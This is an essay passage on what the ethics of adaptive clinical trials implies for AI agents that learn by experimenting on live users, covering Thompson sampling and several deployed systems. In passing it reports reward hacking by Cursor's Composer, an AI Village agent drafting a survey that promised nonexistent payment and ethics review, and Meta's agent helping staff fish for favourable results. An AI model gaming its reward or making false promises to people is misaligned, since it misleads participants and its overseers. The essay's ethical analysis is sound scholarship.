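# What the ethics of adaptive clinical trials implies for AI agents that learn by experimenting on people

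## How adaptive trials and learning algorithms assign people to options

An adaptive clinical trial is a medical experiment whose design changes while it runs, in response to the results so far. It may drop a treatment that is failing, recruit more patients than planned, or give new patients better odds of getting the treatment that is doing well. Software companies use similar methods to decide which advertisement, lesson or message a person sees, and some AI systems now try options, observe the response and adjust without a human experimenter choosing each step. Doctors, statisticians and ethicists have argued for decades about when it is right to learn from patients in this way. The same practice is far more common online but has been debated much less there.

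Some terms apply to both settings. An arm is one of the options under comparison, such as a treatment, a message or a version of a model. A participant is any patient or user on whom an option is tried, whether or not they know it. A learning agent is an AI system that chooses what to do to people, observes the result and changes its later choices accordingly. Its operator is the company or institution that deploys it and sets its objective.

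### Equal chances, fixed in advance

A randomised trial assigns patients to its arms by chance. If doctors chose instead, they might give a new drug more often to their fitter patients, or to their more desperate ones, and a difference in recovery could then reflect the patients rather than the drug. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, call randomisation a defining element of a well-conducted study because it makes the groups comparable and provides a basis for the statistical analysis.

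*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) describes the usual trial design, which fixes the number of patients, randomises them equally and analyses the results once, at the end. Its example is a trial of a drug for high blood pressure. Investigators who want a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 5 mmHg, when patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, need about 190 people per group. Each of the 380 patients has an equal chance of being assigned to either group, regardless of how earlier patients fared.

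It bothers people that the assignment ignores what has already happened. By the time the two-hundredth patient enrols, the results of many earlier patients may be in, and they may favour one arm. An interim analysis is a look at the accumulating data before the planned end, usually to decide whether to stop. A test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty will do so more often if investigators apply it repeatedly and stop at the first positive result, so they have to require stronger evidence at the early looks. Under one common scheme, the difference between the arms must reach about four standard errors at the first look, compared with roughly two for a single test at the end. An independent data monitoring committee often reviews the interim results, which keeps them from the people running the trial.

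### What counts as adaptive

Specialists use "adaptive" in different ways. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, report that some use it only for shifting the odds of assignment, while others apply it to any change, planned or improvised. Their paper, which came out of an April 2025 workshop in Cambridge whose 113 participants included statisticians, ethicists, regulators and patients, proposes a stricter definition. An adaptive design element is a change to some aspect of the trial in response to the trial's own data, where the investigators planned both the change and the accompanying analysis beforehand. The change may concern the number of arms, the odds of assignment, the sample size, the population or even part of the hypothesis. A trial with at least one such element is adaptive. In a fixed design, the planners settle everything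 at the start, and the analysis assumes that nothing changed.

An unplanned change belongs to neither kind of design. Suppose investigators find midway that patients vary more than expected, so the trial is too small to answer its question. If the trial's protocol (its written plan) is adaptive, it may already state when to re-estimate that variation and how many patients to add. Investigators with a fixed protocol must either finish a trial that will probably settle nothing or improvise. Baas and colleagues don't count improvisation as design, because nobody outside the trial could examine it, or its safeguards, before the first patient enrolled. Their criterion is whether someone could have inspected a change in advance, so a trial can change a great deal and still be acceptable.

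### Thompson's rule, step by step

Response-adaptive randomisation, which some authors call "outcome-adaptive", is the adaptation closest to what learning agents do. Assignment stays random, but the probabilities shift towards the arm that has done better so far. In Robertson and colleagues' formal version, each patient's chance of being assigned to each arm depends on earlier patients' assignments and outcomes, and is never zero. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, 15 years before the first formal example of a modern randomised trial. His motive was ethical, as he hoped for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

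Thompson's rule assigns the next patient to each arm with a probability equal to the current probability that the arm is the best one. Applying it requires a way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters. Beta(1,1) is flat, meaning every success rate is equally plausible. As *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains, each success on an arm adds one to that arm's first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second.

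Take two arms, A and B, both starting at Beta(1,1), so that the first person has an even chance of either. Suppose that after eight people A has succeeded three times in four and B once in four. The curve for A is now Beta(4,2), with an average of two thirds, and the curve for B is Beta(2,4), with an average of one third. They still overlap, so B may yet be the better arm. The probability that A is better comes from weighing each possible success rate x for A by the chance that B's lies below it:

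$$P(p_A > p_B \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 f_A(x)\,F_B(x)\,dx = \frac{226}{252} \approx 0.90$$

Here $f_A$ is the density of Beta(4,2) and $F_B(x)$ is the probability that a draw from Beta(2,4) falls below x. The ninth person therefore gets A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.10. A computer can produce the same probabilities without calculating the integral by drawing one random number from each curve and assigning the arm with the larger draw. If the ninth person gets A and does badly, A's curve becomes Beta(4,3) and the tenth person's chance of getting A drops to 0.82. A good result would have raised it to 0.93.

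Eight people are weak evidence for odds of nine to one. If the two arms were identical and four of the eight people succeeded, chance alone would put three or more of those successes in A about 24 per cent of the time. The odds are this high partly because each arm started with a flat prior. Sokolova and colleagues object that a flat prior treats huge differences between treatments as quite likely, when most real differences are a few percentage points. If each arm instead starts at Beta(10,10), as though eighteen earlier patients in that arm had split evenly between success and failure, the same eight results give A only a 0.72 probability of being best. Designers can also make the assignment rule respond less strongly to results. One variant raises each arm's probability of being best to a chosen power, then rescales so that the total is one. A power of one half turns 0.90 into about 0.75,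 and a power of zero restores the coin toss. Choices that designers make before the first result therefore partly determine how fast the odds move.

Russo and colleagues show how a "greedy" policy, which gives everyone whichever arm is ahead, can get stuck on an inferior one. Imagine arms that succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, and suppose that the worst happens to succeed with the first two people. Its estimated rate now exceeds the 50 per cent that the flat start assigns to the untried arms. As more people receive it, the estimate settles near 70 per cent, which is still above 50, so the policy never tries the other two. Avoiding this takes exploration, which means choosing an arm at least partly to learn from the result. Thompson's rule explores selectively. In another of their examples, one arm has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, a second 400 times in 1,000 and a third twice in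 five. The second and third have the same observed rate, but the rule gives the third to 18 per cent of newcomers and the second to practically none because, of the two, only the third might still turn out best.

### The same methods online

Response-adaptive randomisation remains rare in medicine. Robertson and colleagues quote one critic who advises trialists to "Just Say No" when someone suggests it, and they contrast this reluctance with the very wide use of Thompson's rule in machine learning. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that had used the rule by 2017.

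How quickly results arrive probably explains some of the gap, because a trial can adapt only to results it already has. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* gives the extreme case of a voter turnout experiment, where every outcome arrives on the same day. Survival after cancer treatment may take years to observe, while a website can record a click within seconds and soon has another user to assign. A single assignment also tends to have lower stakes on a website, though nothing in the method guarantees that.

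The simplest online experiment is the A/B test. A website shows one version of a page to a random share of its users and another version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do. Apart from its subject matter, this is a fixed randomised trial. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments* uses Google's trial of many shades of blue for its advertising links as its stock example. Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, reports that Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and that a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was in about fifteen at once on any given day.

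A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among arms to collect as much reward as possible while learning which arm is best. The reward is a number, computed from what people do or report, that the system is designed to increase. The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about them only by playing. Thompson's rule is one of many bandit algorithms, some of which use no randomness. A contextual bandit also uses recorded information about each person, so it can give teenagers and pensioners different arms if different arms work best for them. Designers commonly judge these algorithms by regret, which is the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the best arm from the start.

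A bandit algorithm in a commercial product usually meets only part of the definition that Baas and colleagues propose. Its changes are driven by data, and its rule is written in code before the first user arrives. But it usually lacks the planned analysis, because the operator wants more clicks or sales and may never need a publishable estimate of how much better one arm was. If engineers also add or remove arms or rewrite the reward whenever the results disappoint them, their changes are closer to the improvised alterations that the definition excludes.

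In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation for the next choice. A banner advertisement is over once the user has clicked or scrolled past, but a hint from a tutoring program changes what the pupil knows when the next exercise comes up. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and later rewards help determine how it values earlier actions. Much of this training uses simulators or stored records, so it tries nothing new on anyone. When the system trains on live users, their reactions supply the reward. If it also writes its own sentences, nobody can read through all the options beforehand, which matters for any safeguard that depends on approving them first.

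### Who plays which part

A clinical trial spreads its duties over several people and documents. The table sets these beside a typical commercial learning agent.

| Part | In a clinical trial | In an AI system that learns from its users |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Enrols, normally after giving consent | The user, who may not know of the experiment |
| Doctor | Owes this patient the best available care | Nobody |
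| Investigator | Designs the trial and answers for it | Divided: the operator sets the objective, the agent picks the arm |
| Protocol | A written plan, complete before the first patient | The code and the reward; often nobody writes a plan for outsiders to read |
| Outcome | A health result that the protocol names | The reward, such as a click, a rating or a purchase |
| Monitor | An independent committee that can recommend stopping | Nobody independent; the operator may watch its own figures |

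The doctor's row matters most ethically. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out that exploration conflicts with a clinician's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible. Much of trial ethics deals with this conflict. It does not arise where no one has such an obligation, though the person being experimented on may be no better off. A hospital that deploys a learning agent still has doctors with this obligation, and some companies review their experiments carefully. The companies do so largely by choice, because the rules that require research institutions to obtain ethical review and informed consent generally do not bind a firm testing its own product.

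*Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, five researchers at Microsoft, seems to be the earliest paper to treat autonomous experimentation on people as an ethical problem in its own right. Large experiments on users were already familiar. People had designed one that altered the Facebook news feeds of 689,003 users, and it had caused a public row. Bird and colleagues were concerned instead with systems that experiment autonomously, which companies were already trying out on a massive scale. They considered this urgent because such systems were reaching transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. They asked how these systems should be designed, how they affect the people who use them, and why some common remedies for harm might fail against them.

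The slides for their talk restate three principles from research ethics for users: respect for persons becomes protecting users' autonomy, beneficence becomes minimising the risk to them, and justice becomes distributing that risk fairly. The justice principle led to mathematical work fairly soon. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) examined the concern that some individuals or groups get too much of the downside of exploration and too little of the benefit. Their central example was a service that gives driving directions to different populations, a case for which Bird and colleagues had already raised this concern. Such a service has to send somebody down an unfamiliar route to find out whether it is quicker. The wider ethical discussion moved more slowly, and a survey from the same year, *The Frontiers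 of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), still listed the ethics of exploration among the subjects that needed more work.

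## AI systems that already learn by experimenting on people

Since then, several companies and research groups have published detailed accounts, most of them in 2026, of systems that experiment on people with little human help. The systems' builders wrote these accounts, which is probably why they cover the engineering much more fully than the effects on users.

The systems can be compared by who invents the options, who sets the objective, who releases each version to people, and what those people are told about it. In an ordinary A/B test, employees do the first three jobs, and users may never learn that a test took place.

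### A coding model that trains on its users

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI help. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Cursor uses the acceptances and refusals as training data.

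A simplified example from the same post shows how a company can turn such reactions into a reward. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The model can earn 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

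which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so a model that maximises reward shows the first and withholds the second. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and takes account of the suggestion's size among other things.

The training method varies the model's behaviour at random, then makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. The calculation works only on data from the current version of the model, so after every update Cursor gives the new version to its users and collects their reactions. One round took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈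 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Live training uses real people, so developers don't have to simulate them.

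The loop starts from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that is already serving users. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor condenses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions into reward signals. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase the reward. Cursor runs automated tests, including its own benchmark, to check the new version for any significant loss of ability. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it and starts collecting reactions again. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions in one day.

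In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. During training, Composer also learned a few ways to protect its reward without doing better work.

People choose the reward and the tests, but a calculation produces each new version by altering the model's weights, which nobody can read through as they might read a new web page. Neither post mentions telling programmers that their reactions train the model. Cursor may well tell them elsewhere, and the posts themselves are public.

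### Agents that test their ideas on viewers and shoppers

A recommender system ranks videos or products for each person. Engineers improve these systems by thinking up a change, writing the code and running an A/B test. Several companies have now handed much of that work to agents built on language models.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also sells goods through its app, has an AI system called A/B Agent. According to *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), staff start the process by asking for an improvement in some measure. The agent searches a library of past experiments, sorted by business area, part of the app, stage of the ranking process and objective. It then drafts new strategies with specific settings, and a panel of other AI agents scores them on criteria such as technical soundness and novelty. The feasible strategy with the highest overall score goes to a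 live test.

The agent decides what to try next using a record that Jiang and colleagues call an experiment tree. The root is the existing system, and each other node is a version the agent has tried on users, stored with its settings and results. Branches connect each version to the later versions that modify it. Suppose the first strategy moves certain products up the feed. One branch might move them further up, and another might do so only for people who have bought something recently. Comparing a version with its parent estimates the effect of that modification, and comparing versions with the same parent shows which is most promising. The agent scores each version on its gains, minus a penalty for any fall in the guardrail metrics, which are measures that an experiment must not worsen while improving its main target. The agent makes small adjustments to the settings of a branch that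 is doing well, and returns to the library for a different idea when a branch has stalled. It stops when the gains level off, the budget runs out or it cannot continue without breaching the guardrails.

In the reported live test, the agent went through five strategies in eight days. Each round ran on 10 per cent of real traffic, against a control group of the same size. The value of goods sold was 1.1 per cent higher than in the control group in the first round, then 2.6, 2.9, 3.3 and finally 4.829 per cent higher. Human experts working on the same problem took 14 days and ten attempts to reach 2.679 per cent. The margins of error are wide, from 2.38 to 7.27 per cent for the agent's last strategy and from −0.22 to 5.58 per cent for the experts' strategy, so there is good evidence that the agent improved on the existing system but much weaker evidence that it beat the experts. The number of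 orders rose by only about 1 per cent in the last round, which suggests that shoppers mainly spent more per order.

People see A/B Agent's strategies before release, but their job is only to block those that threaten the system as a whole. They don't edit strategies or judge whether the benefits are worth having.

YouTube's agents have more autonomy. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes two of them, both built on Google's Gemini models. One runs every five minutes, proposing changes to the ranking model and testing them on stored data. The other runs once a day, ranks the candidates, tests the best ones on a share of live traffic and ends experiments that no longer look promising. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final figures. The team used to run between one and ten experiments a week, and with the agents it ran around a hundred.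 The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

These agents also rewrite part of the ranking model's objective. The business measures that YouTube's managers care about respond too slowly and noisily to train the model on directly, so it learns from a substitute reward built from signals such as watch time and survey answers. Based on its own analysis of user logs, one agent added a signal for whether someone is actively engaging with the site. The change raised the main YouTube-wide measure by 0.05 per cent, with an error range of 0.02 to 0.08. In another case, the agents adjusted four settings of the reward without stored data, learning only from the results on live users. In two weeks they found a combination that improved both measures the team cared about, which engineers had failed to do over several months.

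*AgentX* (2026), which describes a second Kuaishou system, gives the clearest picture of how many ideas fail. It reports that three copies of the system produced 374 ideas in three weeks. Of these, 106 passed a review, 100 went live on users, and ten did well enough to qualify for full release. Each copy ran about twelve experiments at once, compared with one and a half for an engineer. An engineer's idea was nearly twice as likely to end in full release (5.1 per cent against 2.7), but the agents tried so many more ideas that they still had far more successes.

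The review that stopped 268 of those ideas includes human reviewers, but it seems to have mostly checked whether an idea could run. About 65 per cent of the rejected ideas needed a setting that was already in use, usually by another experiment. Only 1.2 per cent were rejected because they looked weak, risky or unlikely to have any effect. After launch, the system releases each change gradually and stops if it detects instability. It blocks the change if a guardrail metric falls severely. If the fall is moderate, it refers the change to people, who may let it through if the gain is large enough.

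*AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes another such system, which draws lessons from live experiments and writes them into its own instructions for later experiments.

### Where other companies stop

Other companies have automated much of the same work, but their staff still decide whether to experiment on users. NetEase, a Chinese games company, has a system that reads research papers, debates ideas among several agents, writes code and trains new ranking models. The system completed 1,586 evaluations over several months, all on stored data (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026, *AutoLR*). Engineers then chose which candidates to test on users, and a separate review decided which of those to release to all users. The process produced nine releases with recorded gains. Zhang and colleagues also describe PILOT, a system in which fixed programs, instead of a language model, make the statistical decisions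 and check permissions.

Meta's ABTest Agent is even further from autonomous experimentation. Employees design the experiments and decide what to launch, while the agent fetches results, checks them and looks for the causes of odd readings. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model chooses which procedures to run and ordinary code calculates every number. The agent has 97 skills, or packages of instructions for particular jobs, and 52 of them concern whether a result can be trusted. Even so, it has sometimes helped employees fish for a favourable result.

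Its builders had at first imagined that it would automate decisions and even invent treatments, but in 45 per cent of requests employees simply ask for results. Daley and colleagues conclude that demand was more mundane than they had expected. That may be true at Meta, but the agent leaves launch decisions to people, so its usage figures can't show how many employees would let it make those decisions if they could. The experience at YouTube and Kuaishou suggests that some teams would.

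### Agents that recruit their own participants

Psychologists run many of their studies online, where a program can post a task, recruit paid volunteers and collect the answers. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of AI agents carried out such research from the first hypothesis to the finished manuscript. The agents produced three studies of visual memory and mental imagery. For the first, they chose a hypothesis, calculated that they needed 288 participants, planned the analysis in advance and prepared a listing on Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The other two analysed the same participants' data. All three found little or no connection between the abilities they compared.

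A study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114. Paying the participants cost about $4,500, roughly forty times as much.

Wehr and colleagues kept several steps under human control. They specified which tasks and questionnaires the agents could use, partly to stay within their ethics approval, and built the participant information and consent into those materials. They checked the agents' draft listing and chose to publish it by hand, although the software could have launched the study with a single command. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants while the study ran.

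*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that launches its own experiments to find theories that predict people's answers in simple tasks. In one task, participants see two sequences of coin flips and choose the one that looks more random. Auto-Psych starts with several rival theories, each written as a program that predicts the answers. It then selects the pairs of sequences with the highest expected information gain, meaning those whose answers should reveal the most about which theory is right. An agent writes the experiment's web page, and the software puts it online, recruits people through Prolific and waits for the data. One agent then looks for patterns that the best theory misses, another proposes new theories, and those that fit the data well enough enter the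 next round.

Auto-Psych ran nine experiments on coin flips with 359 people and nine on guessing which object a speaker means with 1,659 people. The resulting theories predicted people's answers better than the theories the researchers started with. In a follow-up on the second task, planned in advance and run with 1,108 people, two of the three winning theories did significantly better than the best starting theory. Auto-Psych only explores, in the bandit-algorithm sense of choosing actions to gain information rather than reward.

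Prystawski and colleagues gave the agents strict templates for the web pages and had the software add a consent form automatically, so an agent can't easily leave the form out. But a mistake in a template reaches everyone. In the coin-flip experiments, a template mistake caused the questions to appear in order of expected information gain instead of in random order.

Agents with no template did much worse when GPT-5 was new. AI Village's *Research Robots* describes how its organisers gave several general-purpose models a computer each and asked them to run an experiment on people. The models recruited 39 participants but left out the experimental condition, so they had nothing to compare. One agent drafted a survey that promised payment and an ethics review board, neither of which existed. It never sent the survey out, but the group's plans worried the organisers enough that they stepped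 in and suggested a design without such promises.

### The four questions side by side

| System | Who invents the options | Who sets the objective | Who releases them to people | What those people are told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer (Cursor) | A training calculation | Engineers, through the reward | Cursor, after automated tests | No notice described |
| A/B Agent (Kuaishou) | Agents | Staff | The agent, after a check for system-level risks | No notice described |
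| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Agents | Staff | Agents, after a review that includes people | No notice described |
| YouTube's agents | Agents, from an engineer's first idea | Staff choose the business measures; agents can rewrite the reward | Agents, for live tests | No notice described |
| Wehr and colleagues' agents | Agents, using approved tasks | Researchers set the field; agents choose the hypothesis | A person | Study information and a consent form |
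| Auto-Psych | Agents, within a template | Researchers | The software | A consent form |
| ABTest Agent (Meta) | Employees | Employees | Employees | No notice described |

The last column varies with how people came to take part. Volunteers on Prolific sign up for a study, while viewers, shoppers and programmers are there to use a product and become part of an experiment by using it. An engineering paper may leave out a notice that exists, so the table shows only that the builders didn't consider notice part of describing how their systems work, not that these users were told nothing.

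### Faster, more numerous and unread

These systems differ from ordinary A/B testing most obviously in speed. Jiang and colleagues estimate that an experienced engineer needs several hours to analyse a typical experiment and choose the next settings. That pause gave people a chance to notice a strange result, and an agent can remove the pause. At its fastest pace, Cursor could replace Composer with a new version more than 140 times in a month. If a harm took a month to appear, it would be hard to tell which version had caused it.

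The number of experiments is less new. Large companies already ran many, but each one took an employee's time. If YouTube's agents kept up a hundred experiments a week for six months, the language models cost about $8 per experiment. When ideas are this cheap, the limit becomes the number of people available to test them on. The AgentX figures suggest that this has begun to happen at Kuaishou, since most of the rejected ideas were rejected because there was no free slot in live traffic.

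The most important difference for ethics is that people can now receive options that nobody has looked at. A reviewer at Kuaishou can still read a strategy before it goes live, and Auto-Psych's templates limit what a participant could see. But a reviewer of Tab could approve only the model, because the model writes a new suggestion for the user's current code each time, hundreds of millions of times a day.

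In a small experiment, AI agents tested political advertisements on Instagram users and revised their approach from the results. Bohrnsen (2026), in *Building a fully automated political ads agency*, gave each of four AI "agencies" $100 a week to win subscribers for a newsletter about AI and politics. The agents in each agency wrote, drew and criticised the advertisements, divided the budget and released the advertisements. In the first week, all four agencies split their money roughly evenly across three advertisements. The one running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave its reason as to "maximize first-cycle learning", which makes the even split a case of exploration. After four weeks, the agencies were bringing in nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first week, at less than half the cost per subscriber. They had made 79 advertisements, which Instagram users had viewed more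 than 27,000 times. Bohrnsen describes no human approval of advertisements before release, and Meta, which owns Instagram, barred eight of them for breaking its rules.

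## When learning from people becomes an experiment on them

A shop that reorders whatever sold well last month learns from its customers, but few people would say it experiments on them. Bohrnsen's advertising agents did experiment, and one agent's stated reason was to learn. Many systems fall between these two. The distinction between learning from people and experimenting on them matters because medicine attaches duties to research that it does not attach to ordinary treatment.

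### Treatment and research

The standard account of the difference comes from *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979 after several scandals over research on patients. In the Tuskegee study, researchers denied effective treatment to poor Black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease. *The ethics of clinical trials* (Nardini, 2014) reports that until the 1970s, most people thought a doctor's promise to do no harm was enough to protect patients. But a doctor who is also an investigator has obligations to future patients too, and the people who bear a trial's risks are not those who stand to gain from its results.

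The commission defined practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client", with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as activity meant to test a hypothesis and so add to "generalizable knowledge". Novelty alone does not make a treatment research, so a doctor who tries something unusual on one patient is still practising. However, the commission wanted radically new procedures to become the subject of formal research early on. It thought that any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

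A commercial recommender fits neither definition well, because its operator doesn't design it solely for the viewer's well-being and usually has little interest in knowledge that applies elsewhere. The commission wrote its definitions for medicine and similar professions, where someone who isn't doing science is presumably trying to help the person in front of them, but that assumption is wrong for much of what happens online.

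### Care that learns from every patient

In 2013 a group of ethicists and doctors, including Ruth Faden and Nancy Kass, argued that the line between research and treatment no longer works even in hospitals. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) pointed out that one member, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, was a chief architect of the Belmont Report. The group was writing about the learning health care system, in which hospitals build research into everyday care and use the results to improve the treatment of later patients. Childhood cancer care already works much like this. Doctors treat a very high proportion of these children under research protocols and regard enrolment as the normal standard of care. Such a child is both receiving treatment and taking part in research, so it makes little sense to ask which.

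The group also doubted that research is riskier than ordinary care. Several reviews had found that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them, and by one official estimate more than half of the treatments in use lacked adequate evidence. About 40,000 women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant outside any trial, while only 1,000 joined the trial that eventually found that the treatment was no better than standard therapy and did considerable harm. The rules required ethical review of the trial but nothing comparable for the women treated outside it. They could also require a full review of a study that only analysed existing records. The group concluded that oversight should depend on the risk and burden to patients, whatever the activity is called.

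Faden, Kass and Goodman, in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, add that when the line between research and practice is vague and research carries heavy burdens, people are tempted to redesign their projects so that they don't count as research. Their alternative has seven obligations, listed in a National Academies slide. Most fall on doctors and institutions, such as providing the best care and avoiding burdens that serve no clinical purpose, but one requires patients to take part in the learning. Some commentators objected to that obligation, which raises the problem of consent, and some thought the distinction between research and practice was still useful. In *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, Howard Brody and Franklin Miller (2013) replied that hospitals can become learning systems without rejecting the distinction.

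Both sides have a point, because a learning hospital does two different things. If it records every patient's blood pressure and studies the records later, each patient gets the treatment they would have had anyway. If it randomly assigns patients to one of two accepted drugs, some get a different drug than they otherwise would have. Both activities produce general knowledge from care, but only random assignment lets the aim of learning affect what happens to a patient. A definition of experimentation for learning agents should make the same distinction.

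### Three definitions and four cases

Three definitions of an experiment are in common use. The commission's definition requires an aim to produce general knowledge. Another requires random assignment, and the third requires exploration, which means making a choice partly to learn from it. The table applies these definitions to four ordinary systems.

| Case | Aims at general knowledge | Assigns at random | Explores |
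|---|---|---|---|
| A recommender that always shows its current best guess | No | No | Not normally |
| A tutor that picks hints by Thompson's rule | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A software release that reaches a few users first | No | Only if chance picks the first users | Yes, if the delay is for finding faults |
| An assistant that asks which format a user prefers | No | No | Yes, mildly |

The general-knowledge definition leaves out even the tutor, whose operator may only want better hints for its own pupils. The tutor's lessons could still count as general because they apply to the next pupil, and Kass, Faden and their colleagues noted that knowledge can be general to different degrees. But if a lesson for the next customer is general enough, the best-guess recommender is doing research too, because it uses one viewer's clicks to choose for another. The definition therefore covers either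 almost none of these systems or almost all of them. On the strict reading, it covers the agents that ran psychology studies, which already had consent forms, and leaves out most of what the agents at Kuaishou and YouTube do to viewers. US regulations define research in similar words, which has legal consequences discussed later.

Randomness is easier to observe, but it is a poor guide to whether a system is experimenting on people. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) describes both recommenders and language models as policies that give each possible action a probability. A chatbot that picks its words partly by chance may give two people different advice without anyone studying the difference. Some bandit algorithms, on the other hand, explore without randomness, for instance by adding a bonus to the score of each option they have rarely tried. A company could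 also release its new version first to everyone in Portugal. Those users would run the same risk as a random sample of the same size, and for the same reason.

Exploration fits best, but it depends on the reason for a choice, which is hard to observe. One way to detect it is to ask whether everyone would still have received the same option if nobody, human or machine, could ever use the result. The best-guess recommender isn't exploring, since it would still show the same video. The tutor is exploring, because Thompson's rule sometimes gives a pupil the hint that has done worse so far, and there would be no reason to do that if the result couldn't help later pupils. A staged release is also exploration if the company would otherwise give the new version to everyone or to no one, since some people would then have had different software. If the company staggers the release only to limit the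 load on its servers, it isn't exploring.

Designers can hide exploration inside a rule that appears only to pick the best option. The greedy policy described earlier got stuck because its starting estimate of the success rate for untried options was only 50 per cent. If the designer sets that estimate to 95 per cent instead, the estimate for each option falls below 95 once the policy uses it, and the policy moves on to an untried one. It still picks the option with the highest estimate at every step, but the designer inflated the estimates so that it would explore. The question about unused results therefore has to cover the designer's choice of rule as well as the agent's choice of option.

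The assistant's question is hard to classify. It counts as exploration because it would be pointless if nobody could use the answer, although a doctor who asks where it hurts is plainly practising medicine. It seems better to call the polite question harmless exploration than to narrow the definition, since the user can see the question, can ignore it and gets the benefit. Requiring that the lesson serve other people would exclude the question, but it would also exclude an assistant that turns cold towards a lonely user for a week to see whether the user writes more, and applies the lesson only to that user.

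Operators should therefore treat a learning agent as experimenting whenever the prospect of learning changes what someone receives. Many trivial things count as experiments under this norm, and requiring a committee to review each one would be absurd. The norm is workable if scrutiny increases with risk, as the learning health care group proposed for medicine.

### Releasing the untested version to everyone

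Suppose a company writes a new version of its AI tutor, believes it is better and gives it to every pupil at once. The company isn't doing this to learn, so it is not exploration. Yet every pupil bears the risk that the new version is worse, and without a comparison group the company may never find out if it is. People often call this an experiment too.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" in 2015 for the tendency to judge an experiment comparing A and B more harshly than imposing either one on everyone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues give an example in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. The test drew public criticism, though apparently nobody had minded when the software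 showed no one the messages, and probably nobody would have minded if it had begun showing them to everyone. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had relied on intuition instead of testing, it might have given everyone a worse version.

The reasoning is sound if A and B look equally good beforehand and the company uses what it learns for the pupils' benefit. A pupil's prospects are then the same whether the company gives everyone A, gives everyone B or splits the pupils between them. The split also provides evidence about which is better, so later pupils should do at least as well on average. But if an agent learns which message keeps people scrolling, using that message may leave later users worse off.

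The argument also works only if A and B are the real alternatives. Nine in ten of the ideas that Kuaishou's AgentX tried on users did not qualify for full release. If testing weren't so easy, engineers would probably never have built most of these, and users would have kept the existing system. Comparing the test with a universal release therefore doesn't justify trying those ideas on people. The argument does show that an operator should not escape scrutiny by skipping the test, since an untested release exposes more people to the same unknown effects.

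### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the pattern also appears outside public controversies, in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections from catheters. One group read that he has safety precautions printed on every doctor's badge, another that he puts them on posters, and a third that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. People rated his decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and the average was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

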